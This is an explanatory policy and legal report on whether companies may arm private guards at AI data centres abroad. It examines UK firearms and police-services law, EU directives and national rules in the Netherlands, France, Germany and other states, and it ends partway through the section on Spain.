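# Armed Private Security Outside the United States and the Guarding of AI Compute Abroad

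## What does it take to arm a guard, and why does it matter for AI sites abroad?

Private security is the protection of people and property by companies rather than by the state. Its typical worker is a guard whom a company employs, directly or through a contractor, to watch a gate, patrol a building or escort a delivery. Much of this work is unarmed. Whether a guard may carry a gun depends on national law. Some countries forbid it, others license it for narrow purposes such as moving cash, and in a few, armed guards outside shops are common.

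The differences have begun to matter for artificial intelligence because companies now place some of their most valuable computers in foreign countries. The law of the country where a site is located (its host state), not the law of the company's home country, determines who may carry weapons to guard it. Where private guards may not be armed, armed protection has to come from host-state forces, meaning police, gendarmes, soldiers or other armed personnel under the host state's command.

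### Three legal questions

Arming guards usually requires two permissions, and the guards are also subject to criminal law. A company can hold both permissions and still find that the criminal law prevents its guards from doing what it hired them to do.

The authority that regulates the security trade typically decides who may work as a guard. It may check criminal records, require training, restrict the job to certain nationalities and license both the employer and the guard, but none of this authorizes the guard to carry a gun.

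Authority to carry, the legal permission to possess a firearm while on guard duty, comes from firearms law. The office that grants it is often separate from the one that licenses guards and has different concerns. A permit may cover only a named person, a particular weapon or a particular post. It may also belong to the employer, who then has to lock the gun away between shifts.

Authority to use force is the set of rules on when a guard may use force and how much. Most of these rules are in the criminal law on self-defence, defence of others, arrest and protection of property. Police officers often have extra powers under statute, but private guards in many countries have only the powers of an ordinary member of the public. The rules are strictest for lethal force, which is force likely to kill, even if the person using it doesn't intend to, as with a rifle shot aimed at someone's legs.

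Permission to carry a gun is legally separate from the right to fire it. Suppose a warehouse guard with a valid guard's licence and pistol permit surprises a thief, who drops his crowbar and runs away with a box of computer parts. If the guard shoots him in the back and kills him, the guard has committed a serious crime in many countries, because the thief was threatening nobody's life. A guard without a permit who takes a gun from an attacker and kills him to save a colleague may have a good defence to the killing, but he still isn't allowed to carry a gun at work.

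The warehouse example is especially awkward for AI companies because they mostly want to protect property and data, while the legality of lethal force depends mostly on whether someone's life is in danger. Stealing a rack of chips does not by itself make a thief dangerous to anybody, even if the chips are very valuable.

### What an AI site holds, and what threatens it

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says these clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, but the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

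The chips also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated cost of under half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model. A thief therefore avoids almost all of the expense. Weights do not always stay in data centres, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, expects developers to stop keeping them on researchers' own machines, which would concentrate the risk at data centres.

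The transformers, generators and cooling plant around the chips are of little use to a spy, but Brookings points out that disabling them can take a large cluster offline.

Armed guards make the most obvious sense against hardware theft. RAND describes a break-in at a Chicago data centre, the fourth there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. But RAND also lists 38 ways of attacking a system to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, and only two of those, armed break-in and military takeover, involve open force. A company that spent its whole security budget on armed guards would therefore leave most of these attacks unaddressed. The count doesn't show how likely each attack is, but RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not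 make up for a gap in another.

Arming guards does not protect a site against insiders, who have badges and a reason to be in the building. The attackers in another of RAND's cases effectively had the same access. They posed as overnight janitors at a London branch of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The useful measures against such threats are vetting, searches, access logs and a rule that nobody works alone. Guards can carry out searches without firearms. They are also insiders, with keys and knowledge of the shift pattern, and a gun makes a corrupt guard more dangerous.

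Armed guards can prevent some kinds of sabotage but are of little use against others. Guards can still catch a thief on his way out, but they have to stop a saboteur before he reaches his target. Doing so takes a response force, meaning armed personnel assigned to that task, and walls and alarms that give the force enough time to arrive. Guards inside the fence can do very little about someone who shoots at a transformer from a public road or cuts a power line miles away. Data centres have local enemies as well as foreign ones. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* mentions a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre, and increased contact between the FBI and data centre owners.

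Private guards are not equipped to stop a military attack. A rifle is almost useless against drones like those with which Iran damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf region in March 2026. *When data centres become targets* (Jabbour, 2026) treats attacks of this kind as a shift from cyber risk to physical vulnerability. Soldiers on foot are no easier to stop, particularly if they belong to the host state. To defend data centres in Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup, private guards would have had to fight the state that licensed them. According to RAND, the army sent soldiers to break into data centres across the country that day and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

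That leaves armed guards to deal with the middle of the range: robbers with weapons, saboteurs who come on foot, and perhaps a small raiding party that a foreign government has hired and can disown. Nobody knows how common such raids will be, and neither the Chicago thieves nor the Myanmar army was after an AI model.

### What the published standards require

Most of this discussion uses a scale that comes from RAND's report, which drew on interviews with some thirty experts. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should withstand. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Physical measures make up a small part of every level.

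| Level | Attackers | Physical protection in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre, with its usual guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A guarded site; entry for authorised people only; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; sweeps for intruders, for example hourly; guarding by the AI organisation or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner |
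| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Guards and digital systems on every access route at all times; no entry for one person, or even two, without further approval; no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | "Multiple armed guards" at all times; nobody alone with the system; frequent inspection of devices, for example weekly |

Only SL5, the highest level, requires armed guards. It does so in a single sentence, which does not specify whether they are employees, contractors, police or soldiers. A company in the United States might overlook that omission. In a country that forbids private guards to carry firearms, a company can meet the requirement only with host-state forces. But SL5 also includes SL3, which assigns physical security to the AI organisation or a professional firm, and police are neither. Together, the two requirements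 call for armed guards who answer to the company, and some countries prohibit such guards.

RAND's benchmark covers the theft of weights but not sabotage, so a site that meets it is not necessarily safe from arson. RAND offered it as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance regime. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

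The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI laboratories, has since tried to turn the top level into something engineers can build by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, borrows from ICD 705, the American directive on rooms for highly classified intelligence. The draft calls for the machines to sit inside a sealed shell of walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows, behind pairs of interlocking doors. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

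The draft also requires someone to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where sensitive material is in the open, and within 15 where staff have locked it in approved containers. A running cluster would seem to fall under the shorter limit because it isn't kept in such a container, though the draft does not say so explicitly. Five minutes more or less rules out relying on a police station across town, but the clause on alarms does not specify who must respond or whether they must be armed. As written, the escort rule also treats an armed police officer who enters the machine room in an emergency as an unvetted visitor.

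The draft's omission of rifles means little, because Thiergart and colleagues limited this first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware, and a company in the right American state can hire armed guards fairly quickly. That may not be true abroad. If private guards can carry guns only after a minister signs an exemption or a parliament amends a statute, then getting that authority is itself a measure that takes years. The draft applies its requirements to every facility on the protected network, wherever it is, and leaves open the question of how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices to an equivalent standard. Many of the guards at a foreign site would presumably be local.

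RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. These can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and guns are irrelevant to such leaks. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats data centres as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and recommends that Congress update the rules for them. Such rules would help less with data centres in other countries. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, observes that most of the building is overseas, where US regulators have no jurisdiction.

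### Why the sites are abroad, and who hires the guards

Electricity is the main reason to build AI sites abroad. A large site can need gigawatts of power, and Brookings reports that in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Permits add delay, some counties have already imposed moratoriums on new data centres, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing. Other governments offer plentiful energy, quick approval and subsidies, and Gulf investment funds bring capital that AI developers want. A model also answers users' questions faster from a site near them, though training can happen almost anywhere. The US government has actively supported building abroad. President Trump announced agreements on frontier AI data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing such partnerships with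 security conditions attached.

Few of these sites belong entirely to one company. The owner holds the land and the building, the operator runs the site day to day, and the tenant puts its chips or models inside. One firm can fill all three roles, as the big cloud companies sometimes do, but the roles are often split across borders. Transformer, a publication on AI, reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi company, was building data centres as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft. For a campus in France, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four partners: MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor; Bpifrance, the French public investment bank; the French developer Mistral AI; and Nvidia. In a colocation site, where unrelated tenants share a building, a company may not know whose equipment is in the next room. Lawfare advises developers to find out who the other tenants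 are, and not to choose a data centre in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone.

The guards normally work for the building's owner or operator. If the host state issues firearm permits at all, it will issue them to that company, its security contractor or the contractor's staff. The tenant, whose weights may be the most valuable thing on the premises, has only a lease and whatever security terms it negotiated. RAND's third level rules out this arrangement when the landlord does the guarding. Brookings expects the risks of foreign sites in general to vary with whether an American cloud company or a foreign one operates the facility. A tenant can bargain for its own guards inside its own hall, or lease the whole building, but in many cases the landlord will still control the outer fence, where an armed attack would begin.

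## Can a company have armed guards in the United Kingdom?

In practice, a company cannot arm its own guards at a site on land in Great Britain. It may be able to pay for armed police officers instead, under a power Parliament created in 2023, but only if a minister consents. This restriction depends more on how ministers and chief constables use their discretion than on the wording of the statutes, so a future government could relax it without passing an Act.

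### Guns, batons and sprays

Under the Firearms Act 1968, the police can license some guns, but others need the authority of a minister, the Secretary of State. Almost every weapon that a guard force would choose is in the second group. *Guide on firearms licensing law (accessible)* (2022), a Home Office handbook, lists the weapons that section 5 of the Act prohibits, including machine guns, most self-loading rifles and nearly all firearms with a barrel under 30 centimetres or a total length under 60 centimetres, such as ordinary pistols. An adult who possesses one without the minister's authority normally faces at least five years in prison. According to the current edition, *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2026), the Home Office decides applications in England and Wales, and the Scottish Government decides them in Scotland.

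Section 5 allows the minister to authorise a security guard, but long-standing policy is against it. In *Burke v Secretary Of State For Home Department* (1999), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who wanted back two pistols that Parliament had banned after the Dunblane school shooting. The Home Office had told him that it normally accepted applications from people who needed prohibited weapons for their trade or business, but did not grant authority for personal protection, which was a job for the police. Burke objected that the minister was refusing everyone in his position. The judges said the minister was entitled to have such a policy.

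A guard company could argue that its case differs from Burke because it needs guns for its business and wants to protect chips, not its own staff. The argument looks weak because Lord Justice Henry treated even the exceptions for trade and business as subject to the policy on personal protection. It would also be strange for a minister to allow pistols for the defence of computers after refusing them to people who fear for their lives.

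The police can license bolt-action rifles and most shotguns. For a rifle, the applicant has to show a "good reason", which the *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* describes as a regular, legitimate need for work, sport or leisure. In its guidance, the Home Office has long told the police to refuse certificates for the protection of people or premises, even when the applicant is a security guard. The test for shotguns is looser because the police have to show that the applicant lacks a good reason. But a guard who owns a shotgun for clay-pigeon shooting risks losing his certificate if he brings the gun on patrol, because the police can revoke it if they think he endangers public safety or the peace.

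Section 54 of the Act exempts police officers and other Crown servants from needing certificates for the guns they carry on duty. The exemption applies because they serve the Crown, so it doesn't cover a private guard doing the same job.

Guards cannot rely on less lethal weapons either. Pepper spray and Tasers are both prohibited under section 5, which covers weapons that discharge a noxious liquid, gas "or other thing". The courts have held that electricity counts. Carrying a baton in public is an offence without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse, and since 2021 possessing a police-style baton in private has also been an offence. Handcuffs are legal, but a guard who puts them on someone has used force and may have to justify it.

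### Ships and Northern Ireland

The Home Office authorises private guards to carry prohibited weapons on UK-registered ships in waters where pirates operate. *Authorisation of armed guards on UK registered ships*, a chapter from an older edition of the guide, restricts this to exceptional circumstances. The ship must be crossing a defined high-risk area around the Red Sea, the Gulf of Oman and the western Indian Ocean. The shipping company must already follow the industry's anti-piracy practices and have concluded that they are not enough, and an assessment must show that armed guards would reduce the risk to people on board. The security company, which may be foreign, then applies with a provisional contract and details of the weapons it wants. Officials check each guard, and a first application can cover no more than 30. The authority lasts one year at first and three years after renewal.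 The 2026 guide still has a chapter on ships, so the exception survives, though the boundaries in the older text may have changed.

The Home Office therefore knows how to vet and supervise armed private guards, and could adapt the same process for a data centre if ministers wanted it to. But a company asking for this would have a weaker case than a shipping company, because staff at a data centre in Berkshire can call the police and a crew under attack in the Indian Ocean can't.

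Northern Ireland has its own firearms law, under a 2004 Order, and never adopted the handgun ban that followed the Dunblane shooting. Police there can license a pistol for someone who faces a serious, verified threat to their life, a legacy of the Troubles. This gives a company no general right to arm the guards at a building, though a guard under personal threat might hold such a pistol.

### What an unarmed guard may do

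The Private Security Industry Act 2001 created the Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards after checking their identity, training and criminal record. Working without a required licence is a crime, and so is supplying unlicensed guards. But the Act mainly regulates security that one business sells to another under a contract for services. Guards whom a company employs directly to protect its own premises usually need no licence, apart from door staff at places such as pubs and nightclubs.

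That exemption lets AI companies hire whom they like as guards and train them for the job, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to check the guards at a building that stores model weights. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a colocation operator whose own employees protect tenants' equipment under contract, so a careful operator would get them licensed.

Neither kind of guard has police powers. If a man climbs the fence and walks around the car park, he is trespassing, which is normally a civil wrong and not a crime. The guard may tell him to leave and use reasonable force to remove him. If the man has cut the fence, or is carrying a server, the guard can arrest him under section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That power covers only indictable offences, the more serious ones that a Crown Court can try, such as theft, burglary and criminal damage.

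The guard must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary to prevent injury, loss of or damage to property, or the suspect's escape before a police officer can take over. It must also appear to the guard that an officer could not reasonably make the arrest instead. Reasonable suspicion is enough while the suspected offence is under way, but an arrest made afterwards is lawful only if somebody actually committed an offence. A guard who detains a departing engineer over a missing chip may therefore be liable for false imprisonment if it turns out that nobody stole it.

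Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone to use force that is "reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent crime or make a lawful arrest. A court judges a guard's use of force by the facts as he honestly believed them to be, and allows for the fact that people under attack can't calculate exactly how much force they need. A more lenient rule for householders, which the High Court upheld in Collins (2016), covers people defending themselves in a home, so it doesn't apply to a guard at a data centre. These rules apply in England and Wales, while Scotland relies on its common law, with broadly similar results.

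Section 3 may allow a guard to wrestle a thief to the ground, but killing him to save a rack of chips almost certainly isn't reasonable force. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights separately requires lethal force to be absolutely necessary. Section 3 also applies to armed police officers, so a company that pays for them faces the same limit.

### Paying for armed police

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary is an armed police force that protects nuclear power stations and other civil nuclear sites. Since October 2023, section 55A of the Energy Act 2004 has allowed it to provide police services to "any person" outside the civil nuclear industry. In British statutes, a person includes a company, and section 55A does not require the company to be British. The services must relate to protecting places, people or materials. A place is defined to include equipment and vehicles, so officers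 could in principle guard a building, the chips inside it and the lorry that delivers them.

The customer does not make the application. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority, the public body that oversees the force, applies to the Secretary of State, who has to consult the chief constable. The Secretary of State may consent only if satisfied that:

- providing the services is in the interests of national security;
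- the work will not prejudice the force's primary function, which is nuclear protection;
- it is reasonable in all the circumstances for the force to do it.

Consent can last at most five years. The Secretary of State can withdraw it earlier if any of the three conditions no longer holds, but must first consult the Police Authority and give it whatever notice is reasonably practicable. *Provision of additional police services* gives the customer no right to a minimum notice period. The chief constable must also keep ensuring that the extra work doesn't weaken nuclear protection, so he may have to move officers back to nuclear sites even while the consent is in force.

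The Police Authority must publish the customer's name. It must also publish what it can about the location without harming national security, though the Secretary of State can order it to withhold those details. No such exception covers the name, so an AI company that used the service could perhaps keep secret which building had armed officers, but not that it had hired them.

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* reports that the force took on four non-nuclear sites at the start of April 2025. Judging by the plan's map, these are Bacton, Easington, St Fergus and Garlogie, and the first three have large gas terminals. The force also works on British-flagged cross-Channel ferries. Its list of major customers includes National Grid Gas but no data centre operator.

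The Civil Nuclear Constabulary gives these customers weaker protection than it gives nuclear sites. The force says it maintains armed protection around the clock at both kinds of site. At nuclear sites, it undertakes to deter attackers, defend the material, deny access to it and recover it if someone seizes it. Its non-nuclear mission is to "Detect, Deter and Respond". Officers are to provide a visible armed presence and react to hostile activity "within existing resources", in support of the local police. This mission does not include a promise to deny attackers access to their target.

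That difference would matter a great deal to an AI company. Recovering stolen plutonium solves most of the problem, but recovering a stolen drive is much less useful if the thief has already sent the model weights to someone else. The company would therefore want officers to deny access.

A company could also ask the local police for guards. Section 25 of the Police Act 1996 lets a chief officer in England and Wales provide "special police services" for payment, such as at football matches, and it does not rule out armed officers. But a permanent post at a data centre would occupy firearms officers whom the force needs elsewhere, and the chief officer can refuse.

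### How an AI data centre might apply

Suppose an American AI company rents a whole building near Newcastle to train its best model. It wants two armed officers there at all times, the fewest that could satisfy RAND's highest security level. The company would first have to persuade the Police Authority to apply, which the Authority has no duty to do. It would also need the landlord's cooperation, for example on where the officers would keep their weapons.

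This would be expensive. Keeping two officers on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave, illness and firearms practice. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary gets much of its income from customers, and its expansion into new services has already helped raise its insurance bill.

National security is probably the hardest condition to satisfy, though the government has already linked data centres to it. CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres* reported in October 2026 that the finance minister, John Healey, said he wanted to keep sensitive data used by public services and the armed forces in Britain. A site that runs military or health service systems fits that aim better than one that trains a chatbot for customers abroad, even if the chatbot's weights are far more valuable. The company could answer that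 a hostile state might use a stolen model against Britain, which is a serious argument if the model is good at cyberattacks.

Even then, the Secretary of State would have to conclude that sending armed officers serves national security, and not only that the data centre is important. Few ways of stealing weights involve open force, so a sceptical official might reasonably tell the company to spend its money on computer security first. The company would do better to also ask for protection against sabotage, which is closer to what the force already does at gas terminals.

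The second condition depends on staffing. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's main risks include an inability to manage changing demand for officers and a shortage of firearms training facilities in the south of England. New officers serve a two-year apprenticeship, so the force would struggle to meet a sudden series of requests from data centres. But it is losing some work as nuclear sites close, and it hopes that non-nuclear sites will help it redeploy the officers. It is preparing to leave Harwell in Oxfordshire, a few miles from Culham, which the government named as its first AI growth zone in 2025. The force might be more willing to help a data centre there than one in an area where it would have to recruit from scratch.

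The reasonableness test lets the minister refuse for almost any sensible reason, including the precedent that consent would set. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), a law-firm article, cites the energy regulator's estimate that roughly 315 data centre schemes are waiting for a grid connection. Many will never be built, but a minister who agreed to guard one would have to explain to the others why they didn't qualify. A narrow rule, perhaps covering only sites that train the most capable models or run defence systems, would make consent easier to justify.

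Even if its application succeeded, the company would be guarded by police officers who take orders from the chief constable, not from the company. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary also sends officers to emergencies elsewhere, and covered more than 150 such shifts in 2025/26. The company would need to settle in its agreement whether the officers guarding its site could be sent. It should also ask about drones, because the force still lists working out its drone and counter-drone needs as unfinished.

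### Does data centre policy provide armed guards?

None of the British government's main policies on data centres since 2024 puts armed guards at the sites. The government first classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, the official term for the systems on which the country depends. *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, a press release of September 2024, promised a team of senior officials to monitor threats, priority access to the security agencies and coordinated access to the emergency services in an incident. Coordinated access may help armed police arrive faster, but it doesn't station them at a site beforehand.

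*Data centres*, a government policy paper updated in March 2026, sets out plans to treat data centres as essential services, with the communications regulator Ofcom overseeing how operators manage their risks. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the bill's thresholds as 1 megawatt of computing load for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. The bill also covers foreign operators that provide the service in the UK. Any frontier AI site would be far above these thresholds. Ofcom might one day expect such a site to have better fences and more guards, but a duty to manage risks does not authorise anyone to carry a gun.

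Under the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, which is policy rather than law, the government offers help with grid connections to "strategic" data centres that meet five tests. According to Legal 500, the security test covers secure computing for public services, sharing information with the government and cyber standards above the minimum. ITPro's article *Data Centre Covenant* also lists plans for foreseeable disruption and participation in government exercises. Neither account mentions armed protection.

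Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), another law-firm analysis, quotes the government's view that Britain "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas" as AI becomes integral to defence and the health service. A company that wants armed police could cite that view, which might help its national security case, especially if its own site had strategic status. However, the government has not yet defined "strategic", and it designed the label to decide who gets electricity.

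Homeland Joint Command sounds closer to what an AI company would want. The Ministry of Defence's *UK launches new military command centre to boost homeland defence* announced the renamed and expanded headquarters on 2 December 2026. It commands more than 19,000 military and civilian personnel, whose resources include counter-drone equipment. It also commands the Ministry of Defence's own police and the military guard service. According to the Ministry, the command defends military bases and other defence sites, but for critical infrastructure it coordinates and commands the armed forces' contribution to a joint government effort. Reuters described its role more broadly, as defending critical national infrastructure as well as military bases.

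That arrangement doesn't give a private data centre a permanent guard, and storing military data doesn't by itself make the building a defence site. The government might send soldiers in a crisis. Otherwise, unarmed guards would have to lock the doors, call the police and wait for whatever armed officers the local force could spare.

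## Which European Union states allow armed private guards?

Most EU states allow armed private guards for at least some jobs, but the Netherlands and Denmark do not, and Ireland comes close to a ban. There is no EU-wide permit for armed guards, so a company has to apply in each country. The accepted reasons for arming guards also differ, which matters a great deal to an AI company. Some states allow guns because of what a site contains, while others allow them only if people there are in danger.

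### Why there is no EU rule

EU law, largely through the 2006 Services Directive, usually makes it easier for a business from one member state to sell its services in another, but Article 2(2)(k) of the directive excludes private security. The industry wanted this exclusion, which EUobserver linked to intensive lobbying by CoESS, the European trade association for security companies. In May 2026, according to its *Newsroom*, CoESS also asked for private security to be left out of the EU Inc. Regulation, a plan for a single type of company across the Union.

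Security companies still benefit from the EU treaties, which protect the freedom to set up a business or provide services in another member state. The treaties make an exception for activities connected with "official authority", but the European Court of Justice (2000) ruled in a case against Belgium that private security is not covered by it, although guarding a building can look a lot like policing. In an earlier case against Spain, summarised by the legal database Lexploria, the Court also held that a state could not exclude the whole trade from free movement or require a security company's managers to live in the country.

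An EU member state must take account of checks that a security firm has already passed in another member state, but it can still apply its own gun laws. A Spanish company with armed guards, for example, has no right to bring any guns to Amsterdam. Button and Stiernstedt conclude in *Comparing private security regulation in the European Union* that a firm operating lawfully in one member state can work in another under its home authorisation, which is too simple for armed work.

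### What the Firearms Directive permits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), or Firearms Directive, sets minimum controls on private guns. An owner needs good cause, must normally be at least 18 and must not be likely to endanger anyone. Member states may adopt stricter rules, and national law decides who may carry a gun. The directive does not apply to weapons that the police, the armed forces or public authorities hold under national law, so it does not stop a government from posting police officers at a data centre.

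Two of the directive's categories matter most for a guard company. Category B includes ordinary pistols and revolvers, which people need authorisation to acquire or possess. Category A, which member states must prohibit with a few exceptions, includes automatic weapons and semi-automatic ones with magazines that hold more than 20 rounds for a pistol or 10 for a rifle.

One of the exceptions seems well suited to data centres. Article 9(2) lets national authorities authorise category A weapons to protect "critical infrastructure, commercial shipping, high-value convoys and sensitive premises". They may do so only "in individual cases, exceptionally and in a duly reasoned manner", and only if it isn't contrary to public security or public order. They must review each authorisation at least every five years. The directive defines neither critical infrastructure nor sensitive premises, so a government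 could probably apply the article to an AI site that had no official status. It could also treat a lorry full of chips as a high-value convoy.

This article allows an authority to grant authorisation but does not entitle a company to receive it, and it covers only the most dangerous weapons. A state can authorise pistols for guards under the ordinary rules for category B, or refuse to authorise either class of weapon if it wants no armed guards.

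The directive also complicates hiring across borders. A member state needs another member state's agreement before it authorises a resident of that state to acquire a category B weapon. For example, if a company in Luxembourg wanted to buy a pistol for a guard who commutes from France, the French authorities could block the purchase.

### Do critical sites have to have armed guards?

EU law does not require armed guards. The EU's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive applies to operators that a government has identified as providing essential services. They have to assess their risks at least every four years, write a resilience plan and normally report a serious incident within 24 hours. For physical protection, Article 13 tells them to consider fencing, barriers, perimeter monitoring, detection equipment and access controls. The article does not mention weapons, though a company could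 cite the directive when it asks a national authority for permission to arm its guards.

Article 14, on background checks, may be more useful. It requires governments to set out when an operator may request checks on people in sensitive roles or with access to its premises or control systems. Guards have such access. The checks must at least confirm the person's identity and look for relevant criminal convictions, including in other member states.

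Most of these duties do not apply to data centre operators. The directive's annex places data centre services in the digital infrastructure sector, which Article 8 exempts unless a member state adds its own rules. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies to these operators instead, and it also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems. A government can therefore classify a data centre as critical without the resilience directive requiring its operator to build a fence.

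### The Netherlands, Denmark and Ireland

*Private Security Companies' Firearms Stockpiles*, a 2011 research note from the Small Arms Survey, lists the Netherlands and Denmark among the countries that prohibit security companies from using firearms on their territory. In both, as in Britain, separate laws govern guards and guns. Dutch security companies need a licence under the act on private security organisations and detective agencies, but the Weapons and Ammunition Act bans carrying a firearm without special permission, which guards on land do not get. In Denmark, the act on guarding businesses requires the company to have an authorisation and the police to approve each guard, but neither the authorisation nor the approval allows guards to carry guns.

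Ships are again the exception. Since 2022, Dutch law has allowed armed private guards on some merchant ships in dangerous waters. *CoESS' Facts & Figures 2013* (Cools and Pashley, 2013) lists Denmark among the countries where guards can use weapons on board. Neither exception would cover a data centre on land.

Ireland's position is less clear. It isn't on the Small Arms Survey's list, and its firearms law has no specific rules for guards. The Private Security Services Act 2004 set up an authority to license guards, but anyone who wants a gun must also show a good reason for having it and get a certificate under the Firearms Acts. Since late 2008, the law has barred new certificates for most handguns, with an exception for some target pistols. A company could apply for a shotgun instead, but it would have to convince the police that guarding a building was a good reason to have one, and it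 would probably fail.

When Irish banks needed armed protection for cash deliveries, the police and the army provided it, and the banks contributed to the army's costs. This arrangement is a more promising precedent for guarding a data centre near Dublin than anything in the rules on private guards.

### France: only if lives are at risk

French law let guards carry weapons before 2017, but according to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, this power went unused because no suitable regulations existed. Parliament then created a separate activity called armed surveillance through *LOI no 2017-258 du 28 février 2017 relative à la sécurité publique* (2017), published in the Journal officiel, the official gazette. Ordinary site guards can now carry firearms only as part of this activity. Other guards can have only category D weapons, such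 as batons and tear gas.

In France, a company may provide armed surveillance only where its guards, or people at the site, face an "exceptional risk" to their lives. It must get a special authorisation by showing that its guards have the right training and that it can store guns safely. The prefect, who represents the central government in each département, must also approve every assignment in advance. The approval names the company and covers one place for a fixed period, which can be at most one year according to the trade magazine PSM (2019).

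The law also bars a company that provides armed surveillance from doing anything else. An operator that wanted four armed guards at a data centre's gate and twenty unarmed ones inside would have to hire two companies and make sure they cooperated in an emergency.

French security companies have a fairly wide choice of weapons. According to *Acquisition de munitions d'entraînement par les entreprises de sécurité privée*, from the French gun owners' association UFA, they can get authorisation for weapons in categories A1 and B. France compétences' *Intervenant en surveillance armée*, the official description of a qualification for armed guards, has a handgun option, but its glossary also covers semi-automatic rifles that can fire between 11 and 30 shots without reloading.

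The 2017 law took a long time to have any effect. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, no guard could work with a weapon even after a decree in December 2017, because ministers had not yet issued the orders on training. They issued them in September 2018, 19 months after the law. An AI company that persuaded another government to change its law could face a similar wait.

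A French data centre would struggle to meet the test of exceptional risk. PSM's examples of suitable places are nuclear sites and certain sites in defence zones. Suppose burglars have twice broken into a data hall near Paris at night, when it was almost empty, and taken chips worth millions of euros. The value of the chips is irrelevant to the test, and the burglars haven't threatened anyone. The operator would have a much better case if the police had warned it that an armed group planned to attack its staff.

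Even with a prefect's approval, the guards could not legally shoot a burglar to protect the chips. The French Penal Code allows necessary force to stop a crime against property but expressly excludes intentional killing. Police officers and gendarmes have wider powers under the same 2017 law. They may fire after two loud warnings if they cannot otherwise defend a place they occupy, but only when it is absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. Human rights law narrows that power further. Still, a company that wants someone with legal authority to defend the building as well as the people in it has a reason to prefer gendarmes.

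### Germany and Belgium

Germany also requires special permission, but danger to property can be enough. Under Section 28 of the Weapons Act, a guard company can establish a need for firearms by plausibly showing that it has, or will have, work protecting an endangered person or object, such as a building, and that the work requires guns. The section also covers guard departments inside other businesses, so an AI company could apply to arm its own employees instead of using a contractor. The local weapons authority decides on applications and must also approve each guard before the employer hands over a gun. The guard may carry it only while performing a specific assignment.

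The company would need evidence that its site was in more danger than other data centres and that unarmed guards could not deal with the threat. Previous break-ins might show the danger, but an official could reasonably answer that thicker doors would be a better response. A warning about an armed attack, or repeated sabotage, would make a stronger case.

Permission to carry a gun does not give German guards police powers. The trade code confines them mostly to the rights of any citizen, such as self-defence, plus rights that the customer can pass on as the owner or occupier. At military sites, however, a separate statute gives approved civilian guards, many of whom work for private companies, special powers to stop, search and use force. An AI company that trained models for the armed forces in its own building would not automatically get such guards, because the statute protects military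 areas rather than military data.

Under a Belgian law of 2 October 2017, the interior minister authorises security companies, and armed work requires specific approval on top of the ordinary licence. Belgian officials are used to dealing with armed guards, but a data centre that applied would be asking for an exception. Approval would depend largely on whether the ministry thought an AI site resembled the places where it already allows armed guards.

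### Spain, Italy, Poland and Bulgaria

Armed guards are much more familiar in these four states, which makes an application less strange.

Article 40 of Spain's Private Security Act of 2014 lists jobs that guards do with firearms, including moving cash and protecting explosives. If circumstances require it, they may also be armed when they guard the perimeters of prisons, military sites and other public buildings, "including critical infrastructure". That provision may not cover a private data centre because it is about public bodies. But the same article lets the authorities approve guns at other sites, taking into account factors such as location, the concentration of risk and the value of what the guards are protecting. The value of the AI chips in a data centre seems a strong argument for approval in Spain, although value is not a factor in France.

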